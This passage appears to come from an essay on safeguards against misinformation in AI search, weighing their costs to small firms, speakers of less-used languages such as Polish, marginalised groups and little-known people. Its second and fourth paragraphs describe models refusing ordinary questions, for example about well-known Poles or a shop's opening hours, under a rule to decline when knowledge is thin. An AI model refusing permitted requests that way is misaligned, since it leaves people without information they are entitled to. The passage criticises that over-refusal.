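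Small firms may already be at a disadvantage in AI search. Liu and colleagues studied ten services, and on the most concentrated one, 20 websites received 71% of all citations. In another of their tests, articles on a self-hosted site had not been cited after a week, even when there were 40, while articles on platforms the services already favoured were cited. Favouring those platforms does little to keep out false claims, because many of them let new users publish easily, yet a firm that publishes accurate information only on its own website may go unnoticed.

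Speakers of less widely used languages could face more refusals for similar reasons. Fewer pages in their languages can confirm a fact, and a model trained mostly on other languages will be unfamiliar with more subjects. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Qwen3-14B knew little about even the most popular Polish subjects, so a rule that made it decline whenever it lacked knowledge would block questions about people many Poles know well. The Polish model Bielik would trigger the rule less often. The tests by Metales and colleagues, Schuster and colleagues, and Setiawan all used English, so they don't show how serious the drawbacks of these protections would be in other languages.

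Ranking sources by authority can also discount people who know more than the authorities do. Schuster and colleagues point out that institutions often reproduce inequalities of race and gender, and that members of marginalised groups can be more credible than official sources on those subjects. A tenant's description of conditions in a public housing block, for instance, might deserve more weight than the housing department's.

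Too little caution also harms little-known people. If someone publishes a false accusation against a person with almost no presence online, a search may find nothing to contradict it. How much a refusal harms that person also depends on what the user wants to know. The person isn't harmed if a model declines to repeat an accusation with a single source, but they could lose a customer if it won't give the opening hours from their shop's website.
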